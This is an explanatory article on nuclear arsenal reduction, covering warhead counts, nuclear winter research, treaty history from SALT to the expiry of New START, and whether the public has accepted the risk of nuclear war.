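# Nuclear arsenal reduction and whether the public has accepted the risk of nuclear war

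## What the dispute is about

Nuclear arsenal reduction means cutting the number of nuclear weapons that states hold, by treaty or by a state's own decision. The world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. It was about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington. Most of the fall came in the 1990s. Negotiated cuts have since stopped, and New START, the last treaty that limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

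The public's attitude to the remaining nuclear weapons is hard to read because people's answers to pollsters seem inconsistent. Many say they expect a nuclear war in their lifetime, and most say they favour limits on the weapons. But few mention nuclear war when asked to name the main problem facing their country.

The dispute is between two claims. The first is that society neglects existential threats, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and would act against them if it paid attention. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues similarly that nuclear weapons have "receded from both the public consciousness and political discourse", and proposes films and virtual-reality simulations to draw attention back to them. The second claim is that people who talk of neglect give too little weight to the possibility that the public has looked at the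 risk and accepted it.

The reply only has to show that the public is likely enough to have accepted the risk that neglect can't be inferred from its silence. The neglect claim is harder to establish because it combines a claim about what people attend to with a prediction about what they would do if they attended to the risk more. The prediction could be wrong even if the claim about attention is right. Chatham House itself observes that heightened public concern sometimes makes people view nuclear weapons more favorably, as after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and at other times increases demand for arms control.

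### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

Toleration means living with a risk without acting against it, for whatever reason. Acceptance means knowing about the risk and judging it worth bearing, either for what it brings or because there is no better option. Suppose three families live on the same flood plain. The first has read the flood maps and decided that the cheap rent is worth the risk. The second has never looked at a map. The third has read the maps and wants the council to build a wall, but no longer expects it to. All three tolerate the risk, but only the first accepts it, and a visitor could not tell which family that was by counting the occupied houses.

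"Lack of a better option" could also describe the family that gave up on the council, so the phrase needs a narrower meaning here. People who accept nuclear weapons for lack of a better option believe that no safer arrangement is possible, for example because disarmament would leave honest states vulnerable to those that cheat, whereas people who object but feel helpless believe that a safer arrangement is possible but that ordinary people can't bring it about.

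The public's quiet about the risk of nuclear war has at least three possible explanations. People may have accepted the risk because they think the weapons keep the peace or the alternatives are worse. They may not think about it much because nuclear war seems remote or is too large to grasp emotionally. Or they may object to it but see no way to act. Different explanations may apply to different people, and one person may shift between them.

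Defenders of nuclear weapons say they provide deterrence, meaning that a state prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study that the US Congress ordered, traces the Cold War arms build-up to this doctrine. Each superpower tried to amass enough destructive power to frighten the other out of striking first. A person who accepts the risk on these grounds may still fear nuclear war a great deal and believe that the weapons make it less likely.

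Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs in a person's political choices. Chatham House distinguishes public salience, which it defines as the public's awareness of an issue and concern about it, from political salience, the importance that policymakers and elites attach to the issue. Each can increase the other, since voters press politicians and politicians frame what voters hear. But people may sincerely tell a pollster that nuclear war frightens them and rarely think about it otherwise. This combination of high concern and low salience is roughly the pattern that needs explaining.

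### What the warhead counts measure

There are several ways to count nuclear arsenals, and the counts have lately moved in different directions. The broadest, the total inventory, covers every intact warhead, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The military stockpile covers only warheads that armed forces hold and have available for use, whether deployed or in storage. Of the 12,187 warheads in the total inventory in January 2026, about 9,745 were in military stockpiles. Deployed warheads are a smaller group still, made up of those on missiles or at bases with operational bombers.

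Nuclear weapons are also classified by purpose. Strategic weapons have a long range and are aimed at an opponent's homeland. Tactical weapons, which official documents often call nonstrategic, have a shorter range and are meant for use on a battlefield or within a region.

This last distinction explains a small discrepancy between the two standard sources. Kristensen and colleagues give 3,912 deployed warheads for FAS, while *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 4,012. The same two researchers lead both counts, but the FAS figure covers only strategic warheads, with about 100 American tactical bombs at air bases in Europe listed separately. The SIPRI figure includes those bombs. SIPRI's total for January 2025 was also 3,912, so a reader who compares the two numbers may mistake a difference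 of definition for a year's growth. Russia's tactical warheads, about 1,794, are in neither figure because Russia is believed to keep them all in storage.

The SIPRI estimates for January 2026 break down as follows.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
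| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

All of these are estimates, and some are rough. Most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles, and the end of New START also ended the declarations on which the American and Russian figures had relied. Kristensen and Korda also estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, so crews could launch them at short notice.

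The world's total inventory of nuclear warheads fell by 54 during 2025, but only because the United States and Russia went on dismantling warheads they had already withdrawn from service. Military stockpiles, which exclude those retired warheads, grew by about 130. The size of that increase is uncertain because Russia accounts for about 90 of the 130, and its rise largely reflects a revision of the researchers' earlier estimate. The upward trend is harder to dispute. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year running. The long fall in the total inventory from 70,300 is therefore less reassuring than it may seem, since that total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

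### What a nuclear war would do

A nuclear explosion releases heat that can burn people and start fires kilometres away, a shock wave that knocks down buildings, and radiation. In the announcement of CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), a public lecture at Stanford University, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon estimates that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as radioactive fallout. He says that environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill perhaps ten times as many people as the explosions, mainly by wrecking agriculture. He considers the deaths from explosions relatively easy to compute and this last number difficult.

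Most of the difficulty lies in nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. In rough outline, heat and blast set a city alight. If there is enough to burn and the weather allows it, the separate fires merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. The cooling depends heavily on how high the soot rises, because rain and settling clear it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years. There it absorbs sunlight, so the ground below becomes darker and colder, and rainfall drops. The smoke, together with nitrogen oxides from the explosions, also destroys ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the surface even as total sunlight falls. The overview *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, written for a United Nations panel, puts the start of the cooling within weeks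 of the war and the lowest temperatures two to three years later.

Scientists at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) discussed worst-case scenarios in which large amounts of soot make temperatures fall by more than they did at the coldest point of the last ice age. Fish stocks would also suffer, which limits how much fishing could make up for failed harvests.

It is unclear whether the worst cases are realistic. The National Academies committee noted that many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than now exist. It proposed four scenarios for future research: a single detonation, a regional war with 150 warheads, a moderate strategic exchange with 400 and a large one with 2,000. The largest would use about half of the warheads now deployed. The committee did no modelling, excluded fallout and did not estimate deaths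 or temperatures for any of the four scenarios. Its main finding was that the uncertainty at each step adds to the uncertainty of the next. Nobody knows well how modern cities burn, how much soot the fires would make, how much of it rain would wash out as it rose, or how people and markets would behave afterwards.

According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet substantially, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have tended to think it likely, while scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, have tended to doubt it. Ross puts much weight on this division and argues that the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the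 danger, because striking first is less attractive if the war would freeze the attacker's own fields. That interest may help explain the scientists' positions, but it doesn't establish how much soot would rise, and Ross grants that the uncertainties the skeptics point to are real.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel to examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war, from the first days to the following decades. Its report is due in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the project page of the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The United Nations last did a study this broad in 1988. Unlike the American committee, the panel will cover radiation.

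Even without severe cooling, the damage would spread well beyond the countries at war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* describes how a "limited" exchange could sharply raise food prices and bring down water and power systems far from any explosion, because these systems are tightly linked in the modern economy, with little held in reserve.

### Could it end humanity?

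None of this settles whether nuclear war is an existential threat in the strict sense. The answer matters for the dispute about the public because people often cite nuclear war as the test case for how society treats such threats. If humanity would survive a nuclear war, however horrific, the public's calm about it is weaker evidence of how people would regard a danger that could kill everyone.

The most prominent recent judgement comes from a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*, which reported in October 2026. It examined 17 threats to human health in this century and found "extinction potential" in two: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and the malicious use of artificial intelligence (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). A co-chair of the commission described the risk of extinction this century as "non-zero", which is true of almost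 any risk. The commission evidently meant more than a logical possibility, since it left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes as too improbable to matter before 2100, but how much more is unclear. There is no past nuclear famine to measure, and *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the commission's figures to a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave estimates based on informed judgement.

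People who doubt that nuclear war could cause extinction can still accept that it could kill billions. Toon's estimate of deaths "approaching the population of the planet" would still leave survivors. Many countries would escape direct attack, cooling would probably damage harvests less in the tropics than further north, and a small surviving population with some food might eventually recover.

Nuclear war could also ruin humanity's prospects indirectly, even if the soot did not kill everyone. A war that destroyed the major powers could end international cooperation, lead desperate governments to release biological weapons, or leave the survivors under a lasting tyranny. On this view, better models of burning cities would settle only part of the question.

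## How nuclear arsenals were cut, from the 1960s to New START

Nuclear arsenals used to be far larger. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The world total did not peak until 1986, at about 70,300, because the Soviet Union kept adding warheads long after the United States had begun to retire them. By then the American stockpile had already fallen by a quarter. The world total fell steeply after 1987. Kristensen and Norris estimated in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) that a little over 17,000 warheads remained by 2013.

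Kristensen and Norris also estimate that more than 125,000 warheads have been built, about 97 per cent of them American, Soviet or Russian. Arms control has therefore been mostly a negotiation between two governments. They first capped their missile launchers, later destroyed some of the missiles, and eventually counted the warheads on the remaining missiles, but none of their treaties required either side to destroy any warheads.

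### Capping launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ran from November 1969 to May 1972. The negotiators wanted limits that each side could check without entering the other's territory, which is largely why they limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold and fire missiles. Satellites can photograph a silo, but they can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone or in a storage bunker.

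The Interim Agreement, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each had to scrap older launchers to reach those numbers. The two sides would check compliance by "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote monitoring. The agreement's text, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Interim Agreement* (1972), forbids both sides to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide weapons from it.

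Washington agreed to a freeze that left it with fewer launchers than the Soviet Union but stopped only the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year during the talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, while the United States had added none since 1967. According to American briefing notes, transcribed as *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), the United States also had no plans to build more land-based launchers.

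The United States was meanwhile fitting its missiles with several warheads each, which could strike separate targets, and the agreement did not stop this. A country with 100 silos could replace its single-warhead missiles with ten-warhead ones and go from 100 warheads to 1,000 without building a launcher. The agreement also left out bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The total American stockpile rose by about 2,000 warheads in the two years after the signing.

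On the same day, the two leaders signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Each country could protect two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the reasoning was that a country that expects its opponent to shoot down half its missiles will want twice as many. If neither side could defend itself, neither would need extra missiles to get through, and deterrence would still work with fewer.

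SALT II, which Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed in June 1979, closed some of the gaps. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, each side could have no more than 1,320 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators agreed that once either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as a multiple-warhead missile, even if it carried only one.

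The cuts under SALT II would have been small. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, the Soviet Union would have had to give up about 270 launchers and bombers, while American forces were below the ceiling and could have grown. The treaty never entered into force, because Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still said they would observe its terms, and the United States did so until Ronald Reagan abandoned the policy in May 1986.

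### Destroying missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, was the first to require the superpowers to give up weapons they already had in large numbers. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads.

The dispute behind the INF Treaty began in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile with several warheads that could reach Western Europe. In 1979, NATO decided both to offer talks and to station new American missiles in Europe. The talks repeatedly stalled. They began to progress only after Gorbachev took office in March 1985, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

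By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Workers blew the missiles up, burned their rocket stages or cut them apart while inspectors from the other country watched, which was new. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) describes how up to 30 foreign inspectors at a time lived outside the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and as many outside one at Magna in Utah, to check the vehicles that came out. During the first three years, each side could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year.

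But the inspectors did not watch anyone destroy a nuclear warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* reproduces the treaty's rules for destruction, which specify where to cut a launcher's chassis and how to crush a missile's front section. The rules also allowed the owner to remove the nuclear device and guidance equipment before the missile reached the destruction site. The owner could then store the device or reuse its material in another weapon.

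### START I and the 1991 initiatives

Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and to 6,000 "accountable" warheads, with no more than 4,900 of them on missiles. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* lists a further limit of 154 on the heaviest land-based missiles, a type that only the Soviet Union had. Inspectors visited bases, and the two sides exchanged telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight.

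START I limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads. According to NTI, each had between 10,000 and 12,000 in 1991, so the limit meant a cut of 40 to 50 per cent. The cut applied only to warheads that counted under the treaty, and many of those removed went into storage. Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?* (2026) says the treaty removed roughly 80 per cent of all strategic nuclear weapons then in existence, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

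Tactical weapons were cut through a series of announcements, known as the presidential nuclear initiatives, that needed no negotiation and no vote in the Senate. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would bring home its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and take tactical weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin added to them for Russia the following January.

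The initiatives worked quickly, at least on the American side. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads to 13,708 in the year to September 1992, the largest one-year fall on record, and the number of American tactical weapons has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1991. But the initiatives did not provide for verification, so the United States could not confirm how fully Russia carried out its promises. No treaty has ever limited Russia's remaining tactical warheads.

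### Counting warheads

START II, which Bush and Yeltsin signed in 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. A missile with multiple warheads is a tempting target because one incoming warhead may destroy ten, and a government that fears losing such missiles has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Both countries ratified the treaty, but it never took effect. Russia renounced it in 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty.

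In the same year, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. SORT had no verification provisions of its own, but inspections under START I gave each government some view of the other's forces until that treaty expired in December 2009.

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, restored verification. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800, so that neither side could keep a large reserve of empty launchers and fill them later. Both countries met these limits by the deadline of February 2018. According to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026), it was the first treaty that let inspectors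 directly count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors could pick a missile at short notice, and the host had to let them count its re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on the way down.

New START counted the warheads actually loaded on each deployed missile. The same method would have given a count of zero for American bombers, which have not routinely carried nuclear weapons since 1992, when the air force took them off alert and put their weapons in storage. The negotiators therefore agreed to count each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

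The American force in 2026 can serve as an example, although the treaty has since expired. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) gives 400 warheads on land-based missiles, about 970 on submarine missiles and 300 weapons at bomber bases in the United States. Suppose, in round numbers, that 60 bombers are deployed. Then the two methods give:

| | New START rule | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
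| Land-based missiles | 400 | 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 970 |
| Bombers | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 1,430 | 1,670 |

The force is below the limit of 1,550 under the treaty's counting rule but above it by the independent estimate, even though nobody has broken the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates that up to 800 weapons, not just 300, are available for the bombers when those in central storage are included. The same aircraft can therefore be counted as 0, 60, 300 or 800 warheads, depending on the method.

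START I's rules, by contrast, could overcount warheads, because they assigned a fixed number to each type of missile even if some missiles carried fewer. Near the end of the treaty, Russia had almost 3,900 warheads under these rules, but most analysts put the real number at between 2,600 and 2,700, according to the Arms Control Association. A change of rules could therefore lower a country's official total by more than a thousand without any change to its missiles.

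Supporters of New START said that it reduced arsenals by about a third, since its limit of 1,550 warheads is 30 per cent below SORT's upper limit of 2,200. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* objected that American and Russian warhead stocks need not shrink, because a warhead taken off a missile could simply go into storage. It also noted that Russia had 749 missiles and bombers in 2008, counted by START I's rules, so the new limit of 700 required little reduction. The objection is correct about what the treaty required. The American stockpile did shrink while the treaty was in force, from 4,897 warheads in 2011 to 3,748 in 2023, but that was because the United States chose to retire warheads.

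### How a warhead leaves the world

Crews first take the warhead off its missile and put it in a depot. The warhead is no longer deployed, but it still belongs to the military stockpile. If the armed forces don't expect to need it soon, technicians remove its bottle of tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion and has to be replenished every few years. The U.S. Department of Energy calls such a warhead inactive, though it could return to service with a new bottle.

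A retired warhead leaves the stockpile but may wait years to be dismantled. At the Pantex plant in Texas, workers take the warhead apart, separating the conventional explosive from the plutonium core, or "pit". The United States dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023. The annual number fell from 1,393 in 1995 to 69 in 2023. At the 2023 rate, dismantling the 1,342 American warheads now awaiting dismantlement would take more than nineteen years.

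Dismantling warheads is not in itself a sign of disarmament. According to Kristensen and Norris, the United States had dismantled almost 59,000 warheads by 2013, but only a little over 13,000 of them after 1990. It dismantled the other 45,000 or so during the Cold War, mostly to replace old designs with new ones.

Dismantling a warhead doesn't destroy its nuclear material. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 plutonium pits are stored at Pantex, along with up to 4,000 of the uranium-bearing second stages of thermonuclear weapons at a plant in Tennessee. Some of these parts could go into new warheads, so a reduction becomes hard to reverse only when a country disposes of the material.

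Russia and the United States turned weapons uranium into reactor fuel on a large scale. Under a 1993 agreement known as Megatons to Megawatts, Russia committed to converting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons into fuel, which the United States would buy. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, usually under 5 per cent of reactor fuel, and about 90 per cent of weapons uranium.

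Russian plants cut the metal from the warheads into shavings, burned the shavings to an oxide, purified the oxide and turned it into a gas. They then mixed the gas with uranium enriched to about 1.5 per cent. Each kilogram of weapons uranium yielded roughly 30 kilograms of fuel. Anyone who wanted to make a bomb from that fuel would have to enrich it again.

The last shipment arrived in December 2013. For much of the programme's twenty years, the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Officials usually credit it with eliminating 20,000 warheads, a figure calculated from tonnes of uranium at 25 kilograms a warhead, not from a count of weapons that inspectors saw Russia take apart. The programme worked partly because Russia needed the money and American utilities needed the fuel. Plutonium has no such ready market. In 2000 the two countries agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of it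 each, but the American programme ran far over budget and Russia suspended the agreement in 2016.

### States that gave up their weapons

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had completed six bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantlement around 1990, and the public learned of them only in 1993. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited thousands of warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In May 1992 the three states signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made them parties to START I and provided for the strategic warheads to be destroyed or transferred to Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The last warheads left in 1996. Ukraine, which had the most, received reactor fuel, American money for dismantling, and assurances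 from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022, and people who believe that nuclear weapons keep their owners safe now often cite Ukraine as evidence.

### Why governments made the cuts

Officials often credit arms control agreements for the fall in warheads. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the recent ones deserve this credit, since most of the fall came in the 1990s. The Department of Energy's yearly figures allow a closer comparison for the United States.

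| Period | American stockpile | Change | Agreements and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1986 | 31,255 to 23,317 | −7,938 | SALT I and SALT II |
| 1986–1991 | 23,317 to 19,008 | −4,309 | INF |
| 1991–1994 | 19,008 to 10,979 | −8,029 | Presidential initiatives; START I not yet in force |
| 1994–2002 | 10,979 to 10,457 | −522 | START I in force |
| 2002–2010 | 10,457 to 5,066 | −5,391 | SORT |
| 2010–2023 | 5,066 to 3,748 | −1,318 | New START |

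Cuts to the U.S. stockpile don't closely match the timing of the treaties. The stockpile fell fastest before START I took effect and hardly changed while the United States was carrying it out. It halved in the SORT years, but SORT limited only deployed warheads, and the deepest cuts followed George W. Bush's 2004 order to reduce the whole stockpile. The treaties may still have contributed. Warheads removed from missiles under a treaty may stay in the stockpile for years before the government retires them, so some of the later cuts may be delayed effects. George H. W. Bush also announced the tactical withdrawals only eight weeks after signing START I, when a decade of negotiation had given each side a fairly good picture of the other's forces.

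The simplest strategic explanation for the cuts is that the governments had more warheads than they could use. Much of the American decline after 1967 probably came from retiring battlefield and air-defence weapons that missiles had made redundant. After 1989 the Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe, and short-range weapons in West Germany could hit little outside Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. In 1991 the collapsing Soviet state was also in danger of losing control of its warheads, and Bush's offer gave Gorbachev a reason to gather them in.

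Money mattered too, though it's difficult to say how much. The United States closed its only missile-defence site within months of activating it in October 1975, because it cost too much for so little protection. Congress had already shown little interest in paying for a second site around Washington, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The Soviet economy was much weaker, and Gorbachev wanted to move resources out of the military. But warheads are cheap compared with armies, so the savings from nuclear cuts alone can't have been the main reason for them.

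Historians disagree most about the politics of the late 1980s. Some credit Reagan's military build-up and NATO's new missiles, which gave Moscow something to bargain for. Others credit Gorbachev, who was willing to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to admit foreign inspectors. The timing somewhat supports the second view, since the American missiles had been arriving for more than a year before the talks made progress. But it doesn't rule out the first, because without those missiles the United States would have had nothing to trade. Mass protest may also have contributed.

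In Washington, winning approval for a treaty could require new spending on the weapons that remained. Senate Republicans led by Jon Kyl demanded a long-term plan to modernise the arsenal before they would consider New START. The Obama administration offered about $85 billion over ten years for the complex that builds and maintains warheads, which Liang and Kimball put at an average of $8.5 billion a year. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, but Kyl voted against it.

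Under any of these explanations, a government could still have relied on deterrence. The United States and Russia cut weapons they regarded as surplus, and a citizen who accepted the risk of nuclear war for the sake of deterrence could have welcomed every treaty from SALT to New START. Senator Lamar Alexander, a Republican who supported New START, said the treaty left the country with "enough nuclear warheads to blow any attacker to Kingdom Come."

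## Why negotiated cuts stopped after New START

The United States and Russia have not agreed on any nuclear cuts since they signed New START in 2010. In 2013 Obama proposed that both countries reduce their deployed warheads to as much as a third below the treaty's limit, but Russia showed little interest. The agreements they had have since ended, and the two governments have negotiated no new ones.

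The total number of warheads in the world is still falling because the United States and Russia continue to dismantle retired ones. The number awaiting dismantlement fell by roughly 184 during 2025, more than offsetting an increase of about 130 in military stockpiles.

According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the number of usable warheads reached a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has since risen by 473, or about 5 per cent. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded their arsenals in 2025, and France has announced that it will too. Kristensen and Korda think that new warheads will soon outnumber dismantled ones, partly because the United States and Russia seem to be dismantling fewer each year. The total number of warheads, including retired ones, would then rise too.

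### How the treaties ended

In 2014 the US government accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and countered that American missile-defence launchers in Eastern Europe could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, which left New START as the only remaining treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces.

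New START allowed a single five-year extension, which Joe Biden and Putin agreed to in 2021. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they never resumed. In February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia said it would still observe the limits on numbers but would not admit inspectors. *Nukes Without Limits?*, a collection of interviews from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that some experts regarded New START as a "zombie" from then on.

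On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump called this a "good idea" but his government never formally answered. Russian and American representatives reportedly discussed a six-month version of the offer at talks in Abu Dhabi. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump wrote that day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

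Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Without inspectors to count the warheads on missiles, neither side can check the other's restraint as well as before. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military chiefs in the New START negotiations, told CFR that intelligence estimates become less precise as a result, and that commanders who are less sure what they face will "probably ask for more stuff".

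The two countries' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites also ended with the treaty. If an early-warning satellite stops working, analysts now have less reason to suspect a fault and more reason to suspect that an attack has begun.

### What each government wants from the others

The American government wants a deal that covers China. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February that one of his two priorities was the "breakout growth" of China's arsenal. China's ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", because the United States and Russia had a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first. American officials have been inconsistent about how firm this demand is. Trump told *The New York Times* in January that he would make a deal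 with Russia alone, but after the treaty expired the State Department proposed multilateral talks.

China is still far from matching the American nuclear arsenal, though CFR reports that it could reach parity by 2035. China had at most 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, while the American military stockpile held 3,700. China would have to add about 340 warheads a year to match that stockpile in nine years, or almost 130 a year to match only the 1,770 warheads that the United States has deployed. Matching the deployed warheads is more plausible, because China's arsenal has grown faster in some earlier years than it did in 2025.

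DiNanno's other priority was to limit all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including tactical ones, where he called Russia's lead an "intolerable disadvantage". Rose Gottemoeller, who led the New START negotiations for Obama, also says tactical weapons should be the top American priority in new talks, because the government promised this to the Senate when the Senate approved New START. Russia sees its tactical weapons as compensation for NATO's stronger conventional forces and has little reason to give them up without a substantial concession in return.

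The American demands to include China and to cover Russia's tactical warheads would both require a new kind of treaty. New START capped deployed strategic warheads. China has only about 34 deployed and keeps the rest in storage, so the same cap would hardly restrict it. Russia also keeps its tactical warheads in storage. A treaty that covered either group would have to count stored warheads, which no nuclear arms treaty has done.

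Russia's oldest complaint is about American missile defence, which no treaty has limited since the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Russia has since developed unusual weapons meant to evade defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the United States now wants limits on those as well. Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a missile shield over the whole United States, gives Russia and China another reason to refuse low limits.

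Two conflicts outside arms control have also interrupted the talks. The United States broke off its strategic dialogue with Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine. China declined to continue talks with the United States after a first meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In June 2026, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said that full talks on strategic weapons would require a change in American policy towards Russia, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

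Modernisation programmes are a less direct obstacle. The United States is replacing its missile submarines, land-based missiles and bombers at a cost of about $1 trillion over ten years, and most of these programmes are late and over budget. Replacing old missiles does not break a limit on numbers, but new production lines make it easier to expand the arsenal. Modern forces can also be harder to limit, since more missiles now carry several warheads and many can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

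### Does the United States need more warheads?

American officials who want more freedom to expand the arsenal argue that New START was designed for a world with one major nuclear rival. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told CFR that the difference between 2010 and today is "night and day". He recommends a modest "upload", putting more warheads on existing missiles, because China's growing forces give the United States more targets to cover.

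Suppose American planners want two warheads for each enemy missile silo. If China builds 300 silos, the planners need another 600 warheads. Under a fixed limit of 1,550, they could get them only by taking warheads away from targets in Russia, even though the United States might have to fight both countries at once. On these assumptions, a treaty with Russia alone leaves the United States worse off each time China builds a silo.

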